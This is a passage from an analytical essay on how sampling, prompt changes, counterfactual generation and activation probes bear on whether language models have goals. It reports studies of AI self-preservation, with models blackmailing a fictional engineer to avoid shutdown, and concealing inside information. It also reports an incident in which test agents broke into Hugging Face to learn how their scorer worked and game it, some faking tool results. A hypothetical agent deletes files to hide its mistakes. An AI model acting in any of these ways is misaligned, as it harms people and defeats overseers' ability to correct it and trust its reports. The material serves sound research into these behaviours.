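In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked the models what they had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%.

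With a fixed seed, the model would name the same option every time, say 7, so in one sense the answer is settled from the start. But the seed isn't part of the model's input, so the model's answers to earlier questions can't take the 7 into account. If the player asks for the number one turn sooner, the same seed may produce a 3. Greedy decoding also makes the answer repeatable, but Shkolnikov points out that this doesn't mean the model chose earlier. A model that says 7 in nearly every run may have a lasting disposition to say 7, rather than having chosen it for this game.

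Consistent answers don't prove that a host chose a number either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no secret number but always gave an answer compatible with its earlier ones. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against a host that had picked a number.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model keeps secret plans without writing them down, but not against goals in general. The goal of the agent looking for the March sales total was written in the manager's message, which stays in the context just as "your secret choice is number 8" does. Even the chatbot playing twenty questions may consistently aim to play the game plausibly, since the different objects it names still fit its answers.

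### Choices between options of similar value

Economists and psychologists have a standard model of people who choose differently on different occasions, called a *random utility model*. Each option has a fixed value plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Someone who orders tea 51% of the time and coffee 49% of the time can therefore have settled preferences in which the two drinks have nearly equal values.

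L. L. Thurstone's version, from 1927, draws the random amounts from a bell curve. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 version is usually written today as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / T))

where u_A and u_B are the values of the two options. This is the softmax formula for two options, so if a model answers with a single token, its token scores play the part of the values and T is the temperature.

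Suppose a model chooses A over B in 80% of runs at temperature 1, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the exponent, which squares the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Under greedy decoding, the model chooses A every time. A stays ahead of B at every setting, but greedy decoding hides how strong the preference is, as it did for the models that steered the mouse.

The formula stops working when a model reasons at length before it chooses, because the temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. As in the earlier example of a model with three lines of reasoning, the most likely line may lead to B while the other two lead to A. If the three lines have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, the model chooses A in 55% of runs at temperature 1, in 43% at temperature 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. Changing the temperature reverses the ranking of A and B, so we would need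 a further argument to treat any single setting as showing what the model "really" prefers.

Reasoning can also make choices more variable. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept various sums of money for an inconvenience such as a delay. Step-by-step reasoning made the line between the sums they accepted and those they refused noisier. But *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* found that under some conditions models decide almost deterministically even when sampling at a temperature above zero.

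### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the largest application of random utility models to AI. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

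A single ranking predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

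Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. As one check, they varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted values correlated above 0.99 across settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the answer is a single token, changing the temperature multiplies every difference in score by the same amount, so the correlation should be high whatever the values are.

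Mazeika and colleagues' work on the order of the options is more informative. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 as option A and a car as option B, it answered "A", and it did so again when the options were swapped. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. The example supports them, because $3,000 lies between a sum the model rejected for the car and one it preferred to the car. It also shows that repeating a single prompt can mislead, since ten answers of "A" out of ten look like a strong preference.

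If a model always picks A, averaging over both orders gives an even split. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) cautions that an even split can be ambiguous. Its nearly even result for Claude Opus on matters of taste, such as café names, could mean that the model was indifferent or that it kept choosing the option in the same position. Changing the stakes, as in the car example, is a better way to tell.

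### One ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether noise around a single ranking can explain models' inconsistent choices. If it can, and the noise is independent for each option, then a model that picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

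Seven open models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's choices better by assuming a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Chawla and colleagues compare a model with several rankings to a parliament, but say only that it behaves *as if* it had them. Some of the variety is confusion. Asked which city has more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in another.

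Greedy decoding would hide some of these inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 90% of runs, B over C in 80%, and A over C in 60%. This breaks the rule, because 60% is less than 90%. But under greedy decoding the model always picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent ranking. A cycle like the one with the athlete would still appear under greedy decoding if each person in it is chosen over the next in most samples.

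Other researchers find that a single ranking predicts choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven fairly recent models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Both results can be right, because a ranking can predict most choices even if the rest follow a pattern of their own.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they seemed to prefer. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. A panel of AI judges compared the results without being told which outcome was at stake. Work for a highly ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because work done after an explicit appeal for effort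 won 76.8% of the time.

The models did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, so what their work pays for can affect its quality. This counts against the reply that the models, like a conscientious translator, do equally good work whatever they think of the client's cause. A stable ranking of outcomes therefore isn't enough to show that a model has those outcomes as goals, since it may reflect only how the model answers questions about them.

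### New seeds and new wordings

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models' stated and revealed preferences, used deterministic decoding. It reports that the models' preference rankings were stable across identical runs and reflected "genuine model propensities". But deterministic decoding would produce this stability in any model, even one with no real preferences. The study also averaged over five wordings of each question, and a preference that holds up across different wordings is much better evidence of a genuine propensity.

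Suppose two models choose between A and B under ten wordings that mean the same thing.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A under wordings 1–6 | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Chooses A under wordings 7–10 | 60% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Chooses A overall | 60% | 60% |
| Greedy decoding | A under all ten | A under six, B under four |

Model X's choices vary with the seed, and a random utility model that gives option A a slightly higher value explains them well. Model Y always makes the same choice when we repeat the same prompt, but its choice depends on how we phrase the question. This sensitivity to phrasing is stronger evidence against a goal than model X's variation is. A goal should explain what a system does whenever the desired outcome is at stake. If a change of punctuation reverses the choice while the outcomes stay the same, the outcomes don't explain the reversal.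 Greedy decoding removes all of model X's variation but doesn't reduce model Y's sensitivity to phrasing.

Real models show some of each pattern, and studies differ on how much wording matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) changed only the format of survey questions, for instance by reversing a scale, and found that this often shifted models' answers more than cultural differences shift people's. In *Cash or Comfort?*, changing the language of the prompt raised the compensation models would accept up to a hundredfold.

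Mazeika and colleagues, on the other hand, rephrased their questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors and relabelled the options. GPT-4o's rankings remained highly correlated across these changes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by about 9%, but their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers summarise their results. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A correlation over that range can stay high even if many closely ranked pairs swap order. A survey question with a few neighbouring answers, by contrast, is sensitive to small shifts.

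A tester also has to make sure that the change of wording is irrelevant. A question in another language might suggest a user in a country with different prices, though *Cash or Comfort?* found that its results didn't clearly fit this explanation. Because a trivial change can decide between nearly equal options, results count most against a goal when rewording reverses a strong preference.

### What would hold the goal?

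Whether varying answers count against a goal also depends on what is supposed to have it. Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to when we use a chatbot, which Congdon lists in his reply:

- The model, which is the same in every conversation.
- The hardware instance, meaning the model as it runs on particular machines.
- The virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever machines it uses.
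- The thread, a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another.

Chalmers favours the thread, which can continue when a service switches models partway through a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) prefers the virtual instance and accepts that such a conversation may involve more than one mind.

Some goals may belong to a model's weights and others to a single run. If training has made a model honest, that disposition is in the weights and should show up in nearly every conversation. A goal such as finding the March sales total belongs to one run and ends with it. If a model pursues different goals across a thousand conversations that start with the same prompt, this is evidence that the weights don't hold any one of those goals, but the goal within each conversation may still be settled.

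A random draw can even produce a stable commitment within a run. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the models had no commitment until they sampled a choice, which then became part of the conversation. Their later answers followed that choice in about 99% of cases.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts long enough in a conversation with a chatbot to count as someone we are talking to. One of his reasons is that successive steps may run in different data centres. Another, reported in the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, is that when a model runs stochastically, its internal state at one step leaves the next state largely open, so there is too little continuity for a persisting individual. Birch later added a footnote about temperature zero, where one state does determine the next. Taken alone, the sampling argument would therefore rule out a persisting individual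 at temperature 1 but not under greedy decoding.

The post replies that determinism is irrelevant. It gives the example of a person who lists some activities, gives each a probability, and does whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, the person who goes for the walk is still the one who wrote the list. This seems right, and the way models work supports it. A draw selects the next token but doesn't change the earlier text or anything the model has computed from it. Even at temperature zero, the model's state doesn't determine the whole conversation, because the user can type anything next.

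The character remains a possible holder of the goal, and Shanahan and colleagues locate the appearance of a goal there. Shkolnikov told models to play Alpha, a trading system whose objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and asked whether Alpha had received inside information. Giving Alpha this objective made the models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit Alpha's gains, though the effect was then smaller. A character pursuing returns should have become more candid then. The comparison was exploratory, and checks suggested that the models hadn't represented the payoffs reliably. But they may have been imitating how a ruthless trader talks without pursuing what such a trader wants. Changing what concealment would achieve begins to separate imitation from the pursuit of returns, which repeating the prompt with new seeds couldn't do.

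## What can repeated runs show about what a system does and why?

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how often an agent does something, and repeating it with a changed prompt can show why. A single run under greedy decoding may show neither, even if anyone can reproduce it exactly.

### When the greedy answer is the minority answer

Suppose an agent's first token is A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.3, or C with probability 0.3. If it starts with A, it goes on to act X 90% of the time and to act Y otherwise. If it starts with B or C, it goes on to Y 90% of the time. Under sampling at temperature 1, the probability of Y is

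0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.58

Greedy decoding always starts with A and then takes the more likely act, so it always produces X. A tester who relied on it would conclude that the agent does X, and repeating the test would give the same result. But greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely outcome. Here, sequences that end in Y have most of the probability, split between two first tokens.

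Lowering the temperature can also change which act is more common, as with the earlier model with three lines of reasoning. If X and Y are single tokens, Y falls to 39% of runs at temperature 0.25. A tester who wants to know what an agent will do therefore has to use the settings it will have when people rely on it.

### Acts too rare for a small test

If an agent does something with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

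1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system performs an act in 1% of runs, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and about a 95% chance in 300. A tester who sees nothing in 300 runs can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a lower rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, 300 runs will almost certainly miss the act, while a service that handles a million requests will produce about ten cases. Greedy decoding won't reveal the act at all if a more likely token leads the system to do something else.

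Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they try more queries, so they can extrapolate to up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

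Looking at each query separately also helps with the question of goals. Suppose two agents sometimes delete a file they were told to keep, and we test both on 1,000 prompts. The first deletes it in 1% of runs on every prompt, while the second always deletes it on ten prompts and never on the rest. Their overall rates are the same, but greedy decoding will probably show no deletions by the first agent and deletions on all ten prompts by the second. The first agent's deletions look like slips. If the second agent's ten prompts are the ones in which the file records a mistake the agent made, we have some reason to think it is hiding its mistakes.

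### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how seeds and temperature affect whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen gave 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

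About three quarters of the requests got the same verdict in all 20 settings. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18–28% of all requests. The table shows how many requests got different verdicts when only the seed changed.

| Decoding | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
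| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The seed shouldn't matter under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes the figures in that row partly to rounding differences and partly to the judge, which can give different verdicts on similar responses. The judge alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5's greedy responses. With a different judge, the share of requests on which Llama's verdict changed across all 20 settings rose from 27.3% to 32%. Some of the instability measured at every temperature therefore comes from the way it was measured.

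Raising the temperature didn't consistently increase full compliance, which was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects this was because the models' replies were less coherent, not because the models were more restrained.

The instability was greatest for requests involving copyright. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same verdict. By this definition, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen assigned the topics by keyword, so these groups are rough. One would expect this pattern if training gave the models a clear policy on self-harm but conflicting tendencies about reproducing copyrighted text. A single run would then be good evidence of how a model handles requests about self-harm, but not of how it handles requests for song lyrics.

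For Llama, a single response matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run for greedy decoding and more for higher temperatures. This is sound advice if the product will use greedy decoding. But the 98.7% figure doesn't show how a product that samples will behave, because greedy decoding can consistently produce behavior that sampling produces in only a minority of runs.

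### Changing the prompt

Once testers know how often a model does something, they can alter one feature of the situation and see whether the rate changes. Aditya and Gerson use this method in *Why did my model do that?* to investigate motives. In one experiment, a model has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. Among the company's documents, it finds a legal review revealing that the main client uses the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. The open model Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

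The model might have been concerned about human rights, the law, the investors' money or the company's reputation. Its explanations didn't show which of these motives mattered, because it endorsed many of them at once. Aditya and Gerson therefore removed the possible reasons from the documents, separately and together.

| Change to the documents | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
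| Several of the likely reasons removed together | About 3% |
| Surveillance replaced by something mundane | 0% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times as much effect as removing any other single reason, even though ethics wasn't the motive the model cited most often. But when Aditya and Gerson kept the content and changed who would receive the email, the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. They conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters too, since a model moved only by ethics should have warned all four at similar rates. This is reasonable, but it is odd to address a pitch for funding to a regulator, and the model may have reacted to that. They acknowledge the general problem that it is hard to know everything a change to a prompt has changed.

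Sampling makes such experiments more informative, because greedy decoding can hide a change in the odds, as it did in the test with the mouse on ice. But small effects take many runs to detect. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level), a tester needs about 40 runs of each prompt to detect a fall from 65% to 35%, and about 370 for a fall from 65% to 55%.

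The method can also show that a suspicious act has a less worrying motive than it seems to. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation. Aditya and Gerson traced the deception to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history.

### Changing the reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they act often give reasons for what they are about to do. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those reasons affected the models' actions, using a well-known fictional scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Models sometimes write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then send the threat, which has led many people to think that they blackmail Kyle in order to survive.

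For each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they kept only the text before it and had the model continue 100 times at temperature 0.7. If the outcomes stay the same when the model writes something different at that point, the original sentence probably wasn't important.

A model may drop an idea at one point and come back to it two sentences later, which makes the idea look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues therefore kept intervening until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, sooner than any other kind. They then compared the outcomes of runs with and without the idea, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

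D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of outcome x without the idea, and Q(x) is its probability with it. The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and for self-preservation it was only about 0.001–0.003. If there were only two outcomes, initially equally likely, a D of that size would mean a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as one proposing to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

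Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's statements about survival are rationalisations, and that its decision comes from noticing the leverage and making a plan. The experiment supports this as a claim about the sentences the model writes. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has a goal of avoiding shutdown, because the model could have that goal without writing it down, and the goal might be what produces the planning sentences. Testing this would require removing the threat of shutdown from the scenario and seeing whether the blackmail stopped.

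In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. For each of 40 questions where the hint made the model more likely to choose the wrong answer it pointed to, they picked a run in which the model had followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the start of that run's reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often. The hint had influenced many small steps without appearing in any of them, and a wish to survive could do the same.

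They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on where it comes from. When they inserted sentences they had written themselves or copied from other runs, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences the model produced when rerun from the same point had larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped altogether. A tester who wrote a doubt, inserted it and saw no change might wrongly conclude that doubts don't affect the model.

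None of these experiments would work under greedy decoding alone, because continuing from the same text would reproduce the same run. Sampling also lets testers study rare acts. Suppose an agent plans a threat in only 1% of runs. A tester can take one of those runs, keep the text up to the plan, and change whether the threat could succeed. If the agent goes ahead only when the threat could work, it is pursuing a goal in that run, however unlikely the run was.

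### The same noise under a different prompt

Rerunning an agent with a different customer message and fresh random numbers shows how often it would escalate the case, but not what it would have done with that message in the recorded run. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress this distinction between *interventions* and *counterfactuals*, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Answering the counterfactual question, about the recorded run, means changing the message while keeping that run's random numbers.

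Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random numbers, it may thank the user for asking instead. With the original random numbers, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. Restarting from the same seed isn't enough, because the edited text already includes part of the answer, so the generator would supply its first number partway through the answer instead of at the start. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every step.

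They pick tokens by the *Gumbel-max* method, which adds a separate random number to each token's score and takes the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the formula turns it into a draw from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The method has the same form as Thurstone's random utility model, but with a different noise distribution. Greedy decoding is the same rule with every gᵢ set to zero. The noise is the only random part of sampling, so once it is known, a fixed rule determines the text.

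What the system would have done with the same noise depends on how the sampler uses that noise. Suppose that when a customer's message is clear, a support agent looks up the order with probability 0.5, escalates with probability 0.3 and asks for clarification with probability 0.2. If the message were vague, these probabilities would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the recorded run, the message was clear and the agent escalated. Would it still have escalated if the message had been vague? The table compares Gumbel-max with the sampler described at the start, which lays the probabilities along a line.

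| Recorded noise | Clear message | Vague message |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of 0.6 on the line | Escalates (0.5 to 0.8) | Asks for clarification (0.5 to 1) |
| Gumbel noise of 0, 1.5 and 0 | Escalates (total 0.30, against −0.69 and −1.61) | Escalates (total 0.30, against −1.61 and −0.69) |

The totals use the logarithm of each probability in place of zᵢ / T, which makes no difference to which token wins.

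The disagreement extends beyond these draws. On the line, every draw that leads to escalation with the clear message is between 0.5 and 0.8, and all of these lead to asking for clarification with the vague one. So an agent that escalated with the clear message would never have escalated with the vague one. If a programmer had put escalation first on the line, it would cover 0 to 0.3 with either message, and the agent would always have escalated with the vague message too. With Gumbel-max, the agent escalates under both messages with probability 1 / (1 + 5/3 + 5/3), or 0.231. (Each 5/3 is another action's probability divided by escalation's, using the message that gives the larger ratio.) Dividing by 0.3, the probability of escalation with the clear message, shows that the agent would have escalated with the vague message in 77% of the cases in which it escalated with the clear one.

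All three samplers give the same probabilities for each message, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them. Oberst and Sontag (2019) showed this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* with a similar example, in which changing the order of the options on the line changed the counterfactual outcome. They prefer Gumbel-max because it is *stable*, meaning that the outcome can switch only to an option whose probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the chosen option's. If a change raises a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers its only rival's from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that produced the first token would still have produced it.

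Data can't confirm this principle, though it is attractive. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that, as a consequence, token-level counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed token more probable than it would be in a fresh run. In the support agent's case, the probability of escalation rises from 30% to 77%. Even then, an agent that produces the same token may do something different, for example if the new prompt swaps the names of two commands.

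Recorded noise is still useful for comparisons. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays it to show how a student's essay might have read if it had earned a different score, while keeping the new version close to the original. Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to compare a model's text with what it would have written after researchers edited its internal workings, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated text. But according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), giving several models the same source of randomness can change how they rank in pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited samples.

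The choice of sampler matters least to questions about motives when a reason is decisive. Suppose the agent escalates in 30% of runs when the customer has not received the refund, but in only 1% when the customer has. Whichever sampler the program uses, at most one in thirty of the runs that escalated would still have done so if the customer had already received the refund. With a weaker reason, the rates still show its influence, but whether it made the difference in a particular run may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the tokens, which has nothing to do with what the agent was trying to achieve.

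### Establishing motive after the event

An investigator usually starts with something that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined why they did so in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its two investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

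The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The investigators used AI systems to label the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, but the scorer was the main one for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

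METR says that its staff had no time to check these labels in detail and that the two main motives were often hard to separate. The findings of Macar and colleagues also suggest that the reasons a model writes down may not be what causes its behavior. Here, however, the agents' actions are consistent with the reasons they wrote down. They spent days on ways of deceiving the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information about it for the other agents. Many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which makes it less likely that they were mainly looking for one.

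Reruns could have tested this explanation. Investigators could have rerun an agent from the point at which it joined the attack, but told it exactly how the scorer worked. An agent that wanted only this information would have had no further reason to attack. But the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, about 7% of which contained tool results that the agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. We also can't treat the 700 attackers as independent runs of the same experiment, because they read one another's messages. If the whole episode had run again, a different early message might have led hundreds of them to act differently.

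Courts already reason about events they can't repeat. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's breach of the standard of care. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of questioning to the intentions of a computer program. A human investigator asks what the program did in the actual situation and what it would have done in others, and can use each answer to choose the next question. The paper demonstrates the method on a car crash.

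Judson and colleagues use *symbolic execution*, which translates the program's logic into a formula with variables in place of particular inputs. Software called a solver can then work out whether any situation that fits the investigator's description leads to a given action, without running the program on each one. After a crash at a junction, for example, an investigator might ask whether the car would ever have pulled out if it had predicted a collision. If the solver finds no such case, that is strong evidence that the car didn't mean to hit anyone, at least if the program's predictions guide the car's actions. If the car would have pulled out regardless, it may have been indifferent to the collision. To show that it was aiming for a collision, the investigator would want to find that it changed course when the other car did.

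A solver's answer covers every situation that fits the description, whereas reruns cover only the ones a tester thinks to try. Solvers suit small decision programs, but a formula for a language model with billions of weights would be far too large for existing solvers, so investigators have to rely on samples. If a program uses random numbers, investigators can treat those numbers as another input and use the solver to analyze either the recorded values or all possible values.

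Exact records make these inquiries much easier, because an investigator who has the weights, prompt, software and noise can reproduce the act and then change one thing at a time. But whether an act was intended doesn't depend on whether anyone can reproduce it. When OpenAI shut down its model, the agents' motives became harder to establish, but that can't have changed what those motives were in July. A court can't rerun a human driver either, but it may still find from what the driver said and did that the crash was deliberate.

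## What do internal states show before a token is chosen?

Any test of a system's behavior is partly a test of its decoder. Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers that the forward pass computes before the final scores. The decoder runs only after the scores are computed, so a random draw can't affect the activations that came before it.

Suppose the support agent has just read "refund order please" and is about to act. If the sampler draws 0.30, the agent will look up the order, and if it draws 0.70, the agent will escalate the case. Apart from rounding, the agent's activations before the draw are the same in both cases, and also under greedy decoding. What researchers read from them is therefore evidence about the model at any temperature and seed, whereas a behavioural score can jump to its maximum when an operator switches to greedy decoding.

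By the same reasoning, the activations can't show which action will be drawn. They give the lookup a probability of 0.637, and nothing in them distinguishes the runs in which the agent will escalate. Someone who could read them perfectly would do best to predict a lookup every time and would be right in 63.7% of runs.

### How chance enters the reasoning

Each token the decoder picks is added to the model's input, so when a model reasons at length before it acts, random choices of earlier tokens can affect its later activations.

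Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how often a model's behaviour varies between responses to the same prompt. They tested four open reasoning models for six behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests or siding with a user who is in the wrong, and sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23–88% of prompts led to the behaviour in some responses but not in others. In one example, a model complied in 70% of continuations when its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". With about ten continuations of each opening, that gap could easily be due to chance. The mixed results on so many prompts are better evidence that the prompt often doesn't determine the behaviour.

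The text is also the only route by which an ordinary draw can affect later steps. Models store the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but an operator who deleted them could rebuild them from the text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses this fact to look for influences that the text doesn't show. The experimenters altered a model's activations during the parts of a session that concerned one "zone" and left them alone during the parts about another. They then stopped interfering and had the model choose between the zones. For each set of stored activations c, they calculated

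m(c) = log p_S(c) − log p_U(c)

where p_S is the probability of choosing the zone associated with the interference and p_U is the probability of choosing the other. They calculated m once with the original stored activations and once with activations rebuilt from the same words without interference. Any difference between the two results must come from something hidden, because the words are identical. In a normal sampled run, the original and rebuilt activations would match except for rounding. The draws leave no trace in the model apart from the tokens they selected.

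### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier. They collect activations from many texts, label each with the fact they want to detect, such as which tool an agent went on to use, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also predicts the label on new texts, the activations contain information about that fact.

A probe may find information in a model's internal states that the model doesn't use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

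To find out whether a state affects behaviour, researchers have to change it, which is called *steering*, and observe the result. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averages a model's activations over requests that call for one tool, does the same for a second tool, and subtracts the first average from the second. Adding the difference to the activations for a new request that called for the first tool made the model call the second in 56–78% of test pairs, across eight models. Requests whose activations were about equally far from both averages were more likely to produce a wrong call.

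Steering results can also be misleading, because a large enough change can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Comparing them with the effects of random changes helps to rule this out. If a well-chosen change reliably redirects behaviour and random ones don't, the state probably affects behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test whether reasoning models decide before they reason. A probe on activations from before the decision could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering those activations reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. The highest rates show that a state that existed before the first token was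 randomly sampled strongly influenced what the model did. The lowest rates could mean that this state had little influence, or that the researchers hadn't found the right way to change it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) makes the related argument that when a prompt suggests a wrong answer and the model writes reasoning that supports it, the model must have been considering that answer before it wrote the reasoning. This is plausible when the reasoning reads like an excuse. But the resampling experiments with hints showed that a suggestion can also influence many small steps without any one of them settling the answer.

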